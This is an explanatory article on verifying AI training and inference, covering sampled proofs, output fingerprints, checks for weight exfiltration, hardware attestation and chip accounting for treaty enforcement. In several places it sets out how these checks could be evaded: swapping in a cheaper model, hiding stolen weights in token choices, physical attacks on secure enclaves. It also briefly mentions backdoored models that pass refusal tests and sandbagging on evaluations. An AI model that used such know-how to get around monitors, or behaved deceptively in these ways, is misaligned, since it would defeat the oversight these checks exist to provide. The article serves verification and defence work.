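Provers can already handle an Ethereum block in under ten seconds, but a block contains very little arithmetic. An addition on Ethereum uses three gas, so a block of 60 million gas has room for at most 20 million additions. One pass of a 7-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens takes about 10¹³ multiplications, each with an addition, or 500,000 times as many. If Llama 3.1 405B's training had consisted of a million steps, each step would have been about a trillion times as large as the block. (Ethereum's numbers are 256 bits long, so each of its additions is a larger job, but that closes only a small part of the gap.)

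AI provers are far faster per operation than Ethereum's. FlashProve proves about 17 trillion multiplications on one GPU in the nine seconds it needs for 1,024 tokens. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and a sumcheck prover's work grows with the number of entries in the matrices. Two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices have hundreds of millions of entries, while multiplying them takes a trillion multiplications. Ethereum's contracts have no such regular structure, so a zkVM must account for each instruction separately.

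Ethereum also computes with whole numbers, which translate directly into a finite field, while training uses floating-point numbers, which do not. A proof about a version of the training converted to whole numbers would not show an auditor what the chips actually did.

Privacy also limits who can generate the proofs. Anyone with enough GPUs can prove an Ethereum block because the transactions are public, but an AI developer has to use machines it trusts with its weights and data, so it can't simply choose the cheapest prover.

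A regulator auditing a training run could wait days for a proof, but the wait wouldn't reduce the chip-hours needed to produce it.

### Proving samples from a million-step run

An auditor could limit the cost by asking for proofs of only some steps, chosen at random. The auditor would need as many samples as for re-execution. Checking 29 steps gives a 95 percent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 10 percent of the run, and checking 299 gives the same chance if the trainer falsified 1 percent. The table gives the cost of proving these samples for a run of a million equal steps, as a share of the original run's cost.

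| Overhead factor h | One step | 29 steps | 299 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (re-execution) | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 30% |
| 500,000 | 50% | 14.5 times the run | 150 times the run |

At h = 1,000, roughly VeriLoRA's overhead, 299 proofs would add $30 million to a $100 million run, while repeating the same steps would cost $30,000. The trainer might pay the difference to avoid showing anyone its weights, but the added 30 percent would exceed Shavit's 20 percent limit. To catch a trainer who needs only one false step, the auditor would have to demand 950,000 proofs, which would cost 950 times as much as the run.

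The bottom row uses Baker and colleagues' 2025 estimate of the overhead of proving training, about 5 × 10⁵. At that overhead, proving three steps takes more computation than repeating the entire run, and proving every step would cost $50 trillion. The row for h = 100 assumes that systems for proving training could match the latest ones for proving inference, which no one has demonstrated.

Proving even a single step also takes a lot of computation. One step of the million-step Llama run would involve 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 360,000 times as many as the 13-billion-weight LoRA step that Xia and colleagues proved in 327 seconds. If proving time grew in proportion, one A100 would need 3.7 years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove only part of a step.

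If each step consists of 10,000 equal-sized operations, the run has ten billion. Proving 299 randomly chosen operations would take 0.003 percent of the run's compute at h = 1,000, and 1.5 percent even at h = 500,000. The trainer must commit to the inputs and outputs of every operation in advance, which increases the always-on overhead d.

These savings disappear if the trainer can make its changes as small as the pieces being proved. If it skips 1 percent of the steps and invents their intermediate results, about 1 percent of the operations are false and the 299 samples will probably catch it. If it instead changes one operation in each of 10,000 steps, it has still falsified 1 percent of the steps but only one operation in a million. The auditor would then need about three million samples, and at h = 1,000 proving them would again take 30 percent as much computation as the run itself.

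### Sampled proofs in floating point

*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, applies this idea to inference. The server runs its normal floating-point software while a separate program records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. After the answer is complete, a hash of the record selects a few hundred blocks and tokens, and the prover proves only those.

For each selected block, the proof compares the server's output with a reference calculated from the server's own recorded inputs. The output must lie within a margin that allows for the rounding in that one operation. This keeps rounding differences from building up from block to block, which happens when two machines run a whole model separately. In tests of five models on recent Nvidia hardware, the check rejected none of the nearly four million honestly computed blocks and rows.

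Since the samples come from a hash, the prover can retry in private. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and limits the overall chance of a successful forgery to 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt can have at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance of success. If half of the computation is bad, each sample has a 1/2 chance of missing the bad work, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The design draws 105 samples from each of three pools of work, or 315 in total.

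With this default, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every answer and always pass. Song argues that ordinary cheats go well beyond that limit, since switching to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. Lowering the limit to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. (A live auditor content with a 95 percent chance of detection would need only 29 samples at that limit.)

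The margin for rounding could also let a provider skip some of the computation. When a model reads a long text, many earlier tokens have almost no influence on the next one, so a provider could ignore them and keep the results within the margin. In an idealized test with a 4-billion-weight model and texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this saved 34 to 55 percent of the computation. Recording one more value for each attention calculation reduced the possible saving to between 19 and 37 percent.

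Sampling hasn't yet made the system fast. One version needs only 153 samples because it takes its random choices from an outside source, but it still took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 600 million weights. Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights secret.

### A plan for proving large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that sampled proofs could make it practical to verify pretraining at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Their 2026 proposal works as follows:

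1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
2. At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six blocks of intermediate values in each layer. A device on the network separately records hashes of the messages between machines.
3. An auditor signs the finished chain of hashes. Only then does anyone open the random seed that selects what to check.
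4. The trainer loads the stored weights for a selected step and repeats the relevant calculations on its own GPUs.
5. A zkVM proves that the repeated values match the published roots, and that randomly chosen entries follow from the declared procedure.

The zkVM runs only part of the step. Checking one entry in the product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes one row, one column and 10,000 multiplications, while computing the whole product takes a trillion. The zkVM would do the multiplications with built-in routines for BF16, the 16-bit format common in training, and for 32-bit floating point. The proof would then cover the arithmetic the GPU performed, including the rounding, and the model's design would stay private.

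The network device provides an independent record of traffic, since a trainer could otherwise commit to invented records. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device and physically connects it to the cables. In the weaker version, network cards in the trainer's machines sign their own records, so the auditor must trust the cards' makers. Neither version can record traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

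Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the trainer's costs, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this is the slowdown from deterministic software. The Merkle roots account for 0.5 to 1.5 percent. That estimate assumes a better program than the one they tested, which added 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

The proposal describes its result as roughly five orders of magnitude below Baker and colleagues' estimate, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2 to 10 percent is the always-on overhead d, which excludes the proofs. The older estimate covers only the proofs, the p·h term in the cost formula. If h were 500,000, keeping the proofs below 1 percent of a million-step run would mean proving less than a fiftieth of one step in total. The proposal makes such small samples possible, but its low training overhead doesn't show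 that proving takes less computation than before.

Tiny samples also catch fewer errors. The proposal is inspired by the PCP theorem, which depends on redundant encoding, but a Merkle tree over ordinary intermediate values adds no redundancy. A check of 299 random entries in a matrix with 100 million entries would therefore almost certainly miss a single false entry.

Storage limits how long the auditor can wait. A copy of Llama's weights in BF16 takes 810 gigabytes, and the plan keeps the latest 100 copies, or 81 terabytes. If the 67-day run had a million steps, each step would last about six seconds, and the trainer would delete each copy in less than ten minutes. For the auditor to sample the whole run afterwards, the trainer would have to keep every copy or recreate the missing ones from occasional full checkpoints. The auditor also can't check the optimizer's updates from these copies,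 because they leave out its stored values.

The estimate is based on tests of separate parts and excludes the overhead of making tensor parallelism reproducible. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or training spread over several data centers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a working demonstration would take about three years. They prefer this approach to waiting six to ten years for new chips with verification built in.

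If the system worked, a trainer could also prove claims about an unfinished run, for instance that the total computation so far was below a legal threshold. A regulator would then learn of a breach before the model was finished.

### Proving what a model achieves

Another approach certifies how well the finished model performs without proving the training steps. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed proofs that a model with private weights reached a stated score on a dataset. Customers could then check a developer's benchmark results without running the model. The models had at most about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

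A developer that knows the test in advance can train its model on the answers. zkLLMPoT prevents this by having the auditor choose the test passages only after the developer commits to its weights. Before the commitment, the auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable results. Once the passages are chosen, the developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting value to the auditor without revealing the weights.

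The measure can be the model's score on a set of questions, the difference in its performance between two groups of people, or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The trainer can also prove that the model does better than an earlier version that the trainer has committed to.

The proof covers only forward passes, so its cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 512-token passage, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with checking times below half a second. These figures are for the main operations, measured one at a time on a whole-number copy of the weights.

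Proving a test of 1,000 passages, at 131 seconds per passage, would take a day and a half on one A100. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same test would take about 1,100 A100-hours for a 405-billion-weight model. Llama's training took at least 26 million H100-hours, so the proofs would add less than 0.01 percent.

The proof takes little computation because it doesn't establish how the trainer obtained the weights, including which data the trainer used, how much computation went into the model, or whether the trainer followed its declared procedure. zkLLMPoT would accept a stolen model that reached the required score, even though its name stands for a zero-knowledge "proof of training". Earlier research on proofs of training aimed to show that a declared algorithm and dataset had produced the weights. Liang and colleagues gave up that goal to reduce the computation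 needed for the proofs.

The test can still provide some evidence about the data. An auditor who suspects that the trainer used a particular document can choose it as a test passage and look for signs of memorization. But the auditor must already have the document, and a common quotation could produce the same signs.

The result also applies only to the passages the auditor chose. A model with a backdoor can refuse every dangerous request in the test but comply when a request contains a secret phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase can't tell its proof from that of a model without a backdoor.

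## How are claims about inference checked, and at what cost?

An auditor with a copy of the weights can check inference without a cryptographic proof. The auditor runs the finished answer through the model and compares the results, which takes less time than the provider needed to generate the answer. FlashProve's proofs take about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as one such run.

### Why a request is easier to audit than a training run

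Because the weights stay fixed during inference, an auditor can store one copy of them instead of a long chain of training states. The only other records it needs are each request's prompt, answer, settings and random seed. At about four bytes per token, a request of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the size of one checkpoint from Llama 3.1 405B's training.

The auditor can also check only part of a request. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that treats each request as a single step with no backward pass. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks and records the values that pass between them. The client then picks a block, recomputes it inside trusted hardware and compares the results. A provider that ran a different model would get nearly every block wrong, so checking one block should usually expose it.

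A false answer doesn't affect other requests, so a provider must cheat on many requests to save much money. As with training steps, 299 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheats on 1 percent of requests, no matter how many it serves. But a customer who cares about one particular answer has to check that answer.

Sampling also finds accidental errors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. It also cites tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies scored only 61 to 72 percent on a rough measure of similarity to the original.

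### Reading an answer is faster than writing it

To generate one token, a chip must load the model's weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 loads in about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 16 billion operations, takes 0.04 milliseconds at the speed achieved in Llama's training. The chip therefore spends over 99 percent of its time waiting for data, and a 1,000-token answer takes almost five seconds.

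The model has to generate tokens one at a time, but an auditor already has the whole answer, so it can load the weights once and process all 1,000 positions together in about 40 milliseconds. The check takes roughly as many operations as generating the answer but is about 120 times as fast.

Providers narrow this gap by serving many users at once, so that loading the weights once produces a token for every user, but they still have to load the stored intermediate results for each user's text. Karvonen and colleagues say reading is typically three to five times as fast as writing, while Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put it at three to ten times. At three to five times, the overhead factor h is between 0.2 and 0.33, so checking every answer would add 20 to 33 percent to the provider's computing bill, and checking one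 in a hundred would add at most 0.33 percent. Checking saves less for long prompts with short answers, because the provider also reads the prompt in parallel.

The auditor must generate each token from the provider's preceding text, so that a token changed by rounding counts as a single mismatch and doesn't alter everything after it.

Reading tokens in parallel also groups the additions differently from writing them one at a time, so the last digits of the results can differ even on identical chips. An auditor who wants the faster check must therefore tolerate small differences. This tolerance is less risky than in training, because every request starts from the true weights and a provider can't build up small changes from one request to the next.

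### Fingerprints of hidden values

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). A different model or prompt produces a different list, so the provider can send a short fingerprint of the list as evidence of which model and prompt it used. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. Rounding mostly disturbs the small numbers, so TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. The provider fits a polynomial through these numbers and their positions and saves its coefficients, which take up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the hidden states of all 32 tokens.

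The auditor reads the text in one pass, finds the 128 largest numbers in its own computation and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the exponents, which roughly measure each number's size, differ or if the remaining digits differ too much. In honest runs with different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, and using another model changed at least 125.

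The method made no errors in these tests, although Ong and colleagues had used the same honest runs to help set the limits. For a 13-billion-weight model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. The margin was small when the provider used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

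A larger gap is that the fingerprint shows only that the text and the hidden states match. A provider can write the answer with a small model, have the large model read it once, and send a valid fingerprint. By Karvonen and colleagues' figures, reading takes only a fifth to a third as long as writing, so a provider with a cheap enough small model could save more than half the cost, although they argue that it would still incur the costs it was trying to avoid.

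### Checking the answers used in reinforcement learning

An auditor who repeats only the weight updates in reinforcement learning can use the same checks to test whether the model generated the saved answers. Processing those answers in parallel avoids most of the idle chip time that generating them again would involve.

The startup Prime Intellect relied on this in 2025 when it trained a 32-billion-weight model with the help of strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) explains that outside workers generated the answers, which took most of the computation, and trusted machines checked them with TOPLOC. Checking the answers was up to 100 times as fast as generating them, and making the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1 percent. The system can check a random sample of batches, and workers don't know which ones it will choose.

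The team added other checks for kinds of cheating that TOPLOC can't detect:

- If a small model writes the text, the large model gives many of its tokens a probability near zero. The auditor looks for this pattern.
- Workers could save computation by stopping early. An answer must therefore reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model considered at least 10 percent likely.
- Workers could pick easy questions, so a seed based on the worker's address and the training step determines which questions it gets.
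- The scores that workers report must lie within set limits. A false score within those limits would pass, so an auditor should also repeat the scoring.

The auditor also needs the right version of the weights, which keep changing during training. In the system described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), workers send a four-byte fingerprint for each token so that validators can reject answers from outdated weights. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the latest five versions. For a later audit, the trainer would have to keep every version. At 64 gigabytes each, a thousand versions would take 64 terabytes.

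### A check for users who can't run the model

An auditor using TOPLOC needs the model's weights and enough hardware to run the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces that run with two small neural networks. The provider's network condenses the prompt's hidden states into a four-kilobyte summary. The user's network predicts a label from that summary, and the user compares it with a label computed directly from the prompt. The developers trained both networks only on hidden states from the promised model, so the labels should match only if the provider ran that model.

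In a simpler version of SVIP, the provider could work out the label and construct a matching summary without running any model. This attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. In SVIP, the label therefore also depends on a secret that a trusted platform gives to the user but not to the provider.

The researchers tested SVIP on five models that a provider might promise, with 13 to 70 billion weights, and six that it might run instead, with at most 7 billion. SVIP wrongly rejected 3 to 4.4 percent of honest responses and accepted fewer than 3 percent of dishonest ones. Combining 30 independent checks would bring both error rates below one in 100,000. Each check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

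A provider that collects several hundred prompts under one secret can train a small network that makes a cheaper model's hidden states pass the check. Sun and colleagues therefore change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. They would retrain the whole check after 200,000 secrets, and retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

SVIP checks the hidden states of the prompt, not those of the answer. A provider could therefore process the prompt with the promised model and generate the answer with one that needs less compute. When the answer is long, this saves most of the computation.

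### Using the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues check how the provider chose each token. Much current serving software adds a random number to every possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the seed can regenerate those random numbers and should pick the same token unless rounding has changed the scores. In their tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched.

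For the rest, Token-DiFR measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the auditor's highest total. Suppose the auditor's totals are 7.31 for "big" and 7.30 for "large". If the provider returned "large", the cause was probably a small rounding difference, but rounding probably wouldn't explain a word with a total of 4.10. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

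This method needed at most 300 tokens to separate honest answers almost perfectly from those of a model compressed to four bits per weight. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler compression of the intermediate results a model stores as it writes. A slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time, and only the remaining tokens provide evidence.

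The provider does no extra work beyond using a known seed. The seed also makes it harder to fool the auditor. An older check measures how likely the text is, on average, under the true model. A provider with a compressed model can adjust its temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the average looks right. This adjustment made the older check little better than guessing but had little effect on Token-DiFR.

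Karvonen and colleagues also built a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, that detects four-bit compression from two tokens and uses 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC. It doesn't need the seed but, like TOPLOC, can't show how the provider chose the text.

The error rates depend on which differences the auditor treats as honest. When the researchers combined results from different types of GPU, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became hard to detect in one 30-billion-weight model. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this. For the same model, a widely used program produced differences about as large as those from the subtler compression, so the researchers left that program out of the honest group. They also haven't tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

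Customers who can't get the seed can ask for answers at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. But a dishonest provider could use the promised model only for those requests.

### When the weights are secret

Customers of a proprietary model can't use TOPLOC or DiFR because they don't have the weights, but they can compare a service's answers with a sample they know to be genuine. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers of AI models this way, using 50 answers to each of five prompts. In trials that substituted each of 16 models for every other, the test clearly distinguished honest service from substitution, even between models from the same developer.

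A test like this can't show which model produced a particular answer outside the test. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider who recognizes test prompts can use the right model only for those prompts. Small changes to a model are also hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues report that another test, which compares the statistics of answers, couldn't reliably distinguish a model compressed to eight bits from the original.

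### Catching stolen weights

A developer can also use these checks to protect itself from hackers. Someone who controls an inference server can hide data in ordinary answers. For example, when two tokens are almost equally plausible, choosing the first can stand for 0 and the second for 1. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day. Without safeguards, a thief could send out the entire model in about a day.

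In one design, a secure log records each prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated machine audits a random sample. A thief trying to smuggle data out in the answers can do so only at positions where the auditor would accept more than one token, and a choice between two tokens carries one bit. For a 30-billion-weight model, this left the thief with less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

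The sample of messages to check can be small. At two kilobytes per message, the servers send 500 million messages a day. If 1 percent of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would include about 1,000 messages with stolen data every day. Because reading a message is faster than writing one, the checks would add less than 0.01 percent to the computing bill.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that an alarm based on single tokens works badly. On honest servers running four models, only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed from the auditor's, but 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm triggered by the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most suspicious category went off in nearly every series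 of 250 answers from honest servers, and it never caught a thief who didn't know the seed.

Their own method works like a series of bets. The score starts at 1. Suppose that at most 10 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch with a large gap. If the next answer contains one, the auditor might multiply the score by 5.5, and otherwise by 0.5. For an honest server, the average multiplier is then at most:

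0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of gap. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, even after allowing for errors in estimating the honest rates. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to set the rates.

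The method caught every simulated thief who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief with the seed can change tokens only where two choices are nearly tied, where honest servers also tend to differ. On one model, such a thief sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering an alarm. At that rate, stealing one terabyte would take about three years at the traffic Rinberg and colleagues assume, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens.

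### The debate over Plan A

Governments might use similar checks to enforce a ban on training. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Under the plan, some data centers could run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would record the data entering and leaving the chips, and a separate replay server would rerun a random sample of the work.

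Such an agreement would have to work against governments motivated to look for weaknesses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found none adequate against an operator with a state's capabilities.

Later discussion of the plan included estimates of how much cheating replay could miss. If the auditor has a fraction b of the data center's compute and each check takes h times the original computation, the auditor can check a fraction b/h of the work. A cheater can then expect to submit about h/b false items before the auditor checks one.

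In one estimate, the replay server has 1 percent of the data center's compute but is ten times less efficient, because it would run software written for other chips. It could therefore repeat 0.1 percent of requests, so on average about 1,000 false requests would pass before one was caught. There is a 37 percent chance that the auditor would miss all of the first 1,000, and it would take about 3,000 false requests to give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

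The harm that 1,000 false requests can do depends on their size, so the rules would have to limit the computation and data in each one. Reading answers in parallel could reduce the number of false requests to between 200 and 330, but the auditor would have to tolerate small differences.

The same calculation applies to zero-knowledge proofs. In tests on tiny models, one participant found that proofs took over a million times as much computation as the original work. If h = 1,000,000 and the data center's owner set aside 0.1 percent of the compute for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. About a billion false tokens would pass before one was caught, enough to hide a few gigabytes of data.

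Another participant objected that each token depends on all the earlier ones, which would also need proofs. With 10,000 tokens of context, that would multiply the overhead by another 10,000. The first participant replied that the owner could publish hashes of the keys and values, which are intermediate results the model stores for each token. A proof could then cover only the selected step and take the earlier results as given, since the auditor might have selected any of those steps too.

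Setting out the proof this way showed that the first estimate had left out the new keys and values that each step produces along with a token. For the model Kimi K3, these take up an estimated 30 kilobytes per step, all of which could be false. A billion false steps could therefore carry about 30 terabytes of hidden data between groups of chips.

The participant who made the correction still thought this amount was acceptable. For a model with a trillion weights, 30 terabytes could carry about 30 full updates at one byte per weight. Ordinary training needs many thousands, although compression would fit more updates into the same amount of data. At an overhead of 100, slightly above FlashProve's, the same computing budget would cover one token in 100,000 and reduce the hidden data to about 3 gigabytes. The data center would then have to run the integer version of the model that FlashProve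 can prove.

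## What can recomputation not show?

An auditor can't repeat or prove a computation without knowing that it took place. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and declares a 100-day training run on 60,000 of them. If an auditor repeats the whole run and every bit matches, the other 40,000 chips could still have trained a second model during those 100 days. At the speed reached in training Llama 3.1 405B, they could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times as many as that model needed. Even if repeating a run took no computation, the auditor would have no record of the second run to repeat.

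Recomputing the declared training runs can't show that there were no others, and an AI model trained in secret works just as well as a declared one. Blockchains don't have this problem, because a transaction outside the ledger has no effect there. If Alice signs a payment to Bob and nobody puts it in a block, her balance stays the same and Bob can't spend the coins. A node that executes every block therefore checks every transaction that affects the ledger.

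Recomputation tests only whether a declaration is accurate. Baker and colleagues also want auditors to check three other claims: that the declared work obeyed the rules, that the known data centers did no other large jobs, and that no hidden data centers exist. A cheat will look for the weakest check. If auditors have a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, a sensible cheat will build one whether the chance of catching a false training record is 95 percent or 99.9 percent.

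### Accurate records of unacceptable work

In an example from Baker and colleagues, a trainer could honestly declare a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences. Somebody has to search the data to find the violation, and the rule has to define precisely what is forbidden. A limit on the number of operations is easier to check, but a model trained within the limit can still have dangerous abilities.

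The purpose of a computation is harder to check than its data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the most difficult violation. A fraudster and a crime novelist might ask the same model for the same letter, and a replay would match in both cases, so somebody has to judge the text in context. Cankaya suggests giving this job to AI "inspector agents", which would have to resist any misleading instructions that a cheat hid in the text.

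An exact repeat also reproduces any dangerous behavior the model has learned. Evaluators have to test the model to find out whether it is safe, and Baker and colleagues call today's tests for risks limited. One difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Recomputation can still help by showing that the company serves customers the same model the evaluators tested.

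### Accounting for every chip

Auditors could try to rule out secret runs by accounting for every chip that could be used for one. Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up very little space. Their proposals cover work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for months.

Auditors would first need to know where the chips are. They could track a random sample from factory to destruction, checking locations and owners through inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. They would also have to trace chips sold before the scheme began, and to trust the inspectors and the factories' production records. Nobody has published a total cost for such a scheme.

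Inspectors could use satellite images and records from data center equipment suppliers to look for hidden sites. Underground sites and training spread across many small sites would be difficult to find this way. Shavit calculated how many inspectors would be needed to visit chips whose owners were already known, so those numbers don't include the inspectors needed for this search.

Sensors in known data centers could measure chips' power use, heat and electromagnetic signals. Auditors would look for declared jobs that took suspiciously long or used more power than they should. The auditors would have to trust the sensors and their own estimates of how efficiently an honest operator would run the same job. Putting a sensor on every chip would require making and installing millions of them. Using one per server rack would cost less but give less precise results.

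Small errors in these measurements can hide large training runs. Suppose auditors can account for the work of 100,000 H100s only to within 5 percent. An operator could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips. At the speed used above, those chips would do about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is more than enough to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Cankaya describes another test, which checks whether a machine has room for an undeclared model. The auditor fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for the values at random positions. A machine that has kept an undeclared model in memory must have discarded some of the random data, so it can't return every value promptly. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives hours. The servers can't do their normal work during the test. The auditor also has to be able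 to tell from the response times whether a server is fetching values from another machine, which Cankaya says nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Hardware that vouches for its own work

Auditors could avoid some of these measurements if chips kept trustworthy records of what they ran. Many server chips already include part of what this would take, the trusted hardware mentioned earlier, which is called a trusted execution environment. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this hardware lets a cloud company run the chip while the chip's maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

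Outsiders can check the environment through attestation. On a machine with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, the processor first sets up an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator never holds. It measures the software that loads by hashing it, then signs the measurement with a key that Intel has certified. The GPU produces a similar signed report about its own firmware and settings. The auditor checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the software it approved. Once these checks succeed, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection.

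An approved program can then sign a statement naming the model it ran, the input and the output. The auditor learns where the output came from without repeating any of the computation. In the cost formula, p is zero and d covers the whole cost.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this cost on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They ran the same jobs with the protection on and off:

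| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with software adapted to the protection | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, 229-billion-weight model | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Inference on one GPU slowed by 35 to 39 percent with standard software, mainly because the program kept waiting for encrypted data to finish copying. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed. In training, the slowdown came entirely from encrypting the data sent between chips.

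If attestation adds 13 percent to the cost of training, it would add $13 million to a $100 million run, while repeating 299 sampled steps would cost about $30,000 plus the cost of making the run reproducible. But attestation covers every step, so a trainer couldn't hide one false step among a million unless the hardware failed. Attestation could add more than 13 percent to a large run, because GPUs in different machines can't exchange data directly over the network with the protection on, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines. Their employer, Confidential.ai, also has an evident interest in the technology.

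### Trusting the chipmaker and the building

The auditor has to trust Intel and Nvidia to design the chips properly and protect their signing keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, points out that the GPU's protection also depends on the virtual machine on the main processor. That virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and can change the GPU's settings. A serious flaw in either company's part of the system could therefore expose the whole job. Rival governments would have another reason for doubt, since one of them may have influence over the chip's maker.

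The protection is weakest against someone who can open the machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of generative models, assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware is sound and excludes physical attacks. This can be reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's physical security, but less so in an audit, where the party under suspicion often owns the building that houses the machine.

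Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that such attacks don't require a wealthy government's resources. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that still counted as fully trusted, which let them sign false attestations. They also ran GPU jobs without protection while presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer.

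Intel and AMD, the other main maker of server processors, do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks. Intel indicated that a software update couldn't fix the memory encryption in its current processors. Schneier objects that secure enclaves (another name for these environments) are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of attacker. Some services have responded by accepting attestations only from processors in buildings they know to be secure, but an auditor who does the same needs guards and inspections again.

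Attacks that need no physical access are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Chipmakers can fix some flaws with updates, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Even perfect attestation wouldn't reveal a secret run on a machine with the feature turned off. To close this gap, chips would have to record all their work, or be unable to run without regular permission. Baker and colleagues warn that making such a lock tamper-proof is a major technical challenge, and that whoever controlled the permissions could use them against a rival. New chips would also take years to replace a meaningful share of those in use.

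### Recording what enters and leaves

Auditors who don't trust the chips could instead record the data that enters and leaves the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a network tap that hashes the contents of all this traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data. When the auditor later picks some of the hashes, the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared jobs explain it.

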